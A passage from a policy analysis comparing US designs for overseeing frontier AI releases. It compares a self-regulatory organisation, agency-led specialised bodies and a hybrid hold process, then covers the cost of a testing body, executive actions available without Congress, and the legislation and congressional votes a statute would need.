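Thomas's SRO would stop the release automatically, because a model has to pass its test before deployment. The developer would first try to settle the dispute with the SRO's staff, then go through formal adjudication, and could then appeal to the SRO's board, the supervising agency and finally a federal court. The design sets no time limits for these stages. If settlement talks and adjudication took two weeks, the board 30 days and the agency 60, the developer would get the agency's decision on 24 August, 12 weeks after the planned release. The rival would need to pass the same test if its model was above the threshold. A rival with a model just below the threshold could go ahead unless the agency designated it in time.

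This long wait is also the design's main constitutional weakness, because a private body would keep the product off the market for weeks before any official had considered the body's decision. FINRA similarly tried to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case.

Under the Cato Institute's plan, the cyber body would recommend a delay and CISA would decide. Congress would set the deadline for that decision, and if it were ten days, CISA would have to rule by 22 May. CISA might allow the model's release on 1 June with a provisional certificate, on condition that only vetted security firms could use its hacking abilities while the developer fixed the filter. If CISA blocked the release, the developer could appeal to a federal court that Congress had named for these cases. Because CISA's authority would come from a statute, it would also cover the rival if CAISI counted the rival's model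 as a frontier one.

| Arrangement | Who can delay the release | For how long | Who hears the appeal | What binds a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-only body | An arbitrator, with a court's help | As long as the contract allows, perhaps 30 days | The arbitral panel; courts on narrow grounds | Nothing |
| IVO under SB 813 | Nobody | No delay | Nobody | Nothing |
| Single SRO | The SRO, by refusing a pass | Until the model passes or the developer wins; no time limit | The board, the supervising agency, then a federal court | The same rules, if its model is above the threshold |
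| Specialised bodies | A federal agency, on the body's advice | Until the agency's deadline, then as the agency orders | A designated federal court | The agency's order, if CAISI's threshold covers the model |

A statute could combine the single SRO, which best protects the public in the first few days, with the specialised bodies, which give the developer the fairest hearing. When a model fails, an official could impose a hold of up to 14 days on the testers' advice. The hold would lapse unless the agency had reviewed the evidence and confirmed the hold by then. In this example, the agency would have to decide by 26 May, six days before the planned release. A smaller body that tested models only a week before release would leave no time for this process, so the statute should also require developers to submit models at least 30 days before release.

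### What 200 engineers would cost

Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a body with 200 of them would spend about $200 million a year on their pay. If five developers split that equally, each would pay about $40 million a year.

The figure leaves out the substantial computing power that Hassabis expects the body to need for large-scale tests. It also leaves out examiners, lawyers, managers, people to hear appeals, secure premises for classified work, and a reserve in case a large payer left. The supervising agency would have a separate budget for its own experts. If all this tripled the cost, which is only a guess, the total would be $600 million.

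Even that is small for this industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026. The 200 salaries amount to about 0.03% of that, and the larger total of $600 million to less than 0.1%. The comparison is rough, because the $725 billion covers much more than frontier models and excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, but cost is still a poor argument against a well-staffed body. Finding 200 qualified people who don't want to work for a developer would probably be harder than paying them.

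Thomas proposes collecting the money from computing providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. A company that trains one small model would pay little, and the levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American servers. Developers would still have some influence, since Google and Microsoft both build models and sell computing, and would take a close interest in the SRO's budget.

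### What the President can do without Congress

Thomas suggests that the President could begin by using a voluntary agreement among developers, under the Defense Production Act, to form an early version of the SRO. It would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. Federal departments could then refuse to buy models from developers that did not follow the approved guidelines. Developers might join to stay eligible for federal contracts, or to influence rules that Congress could later make binding.

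Export controls are a harsher tool that the administration has already used. They worked quickly against Anthropic in June, but the restriction ended in private negotiations and left no standard for the next case. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

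Federal prosecutors can also enforce existing law. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will develop guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. If prosecutors were told in that guidance to consider whether a model had passed a recognised body's tests, the results would gain some weight as evidence without new legislation.

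The administration is meanwhile setting deadlines under the White House accord. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An independent committee of each company's board should also meet by the January date to review compliance. These deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but missing one is not illegal.

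Most of the powers in the two detailed proposals need a statute. Congress would have to:

- require every frontier developer to obey the body's rules, whether or not it wanted to join;
- give the body's penalties legal force and set out the appeals;
- let an agency block a model's release within the United States for safety reasons;
- impose the levy on computing providers;
- turn CAISI into a supervising agency with powers of its own;
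- stop cloud companies from offering foreign models that have not passed the tests;
- exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law more broadly than the Defense Production Act does.

The Treasury plan would also need legislation if the new body were to bind developers, because the SEC's power over SROs comes from securities laws. A general duty to report incidents, which Clayton's Force is considering, probably requires legislation too.

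Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. An AI statute would therefore need some Republican votes and, in practice, the signature of a President who has promised not to stifle the industry. Democrats also have to settle which committees would write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.
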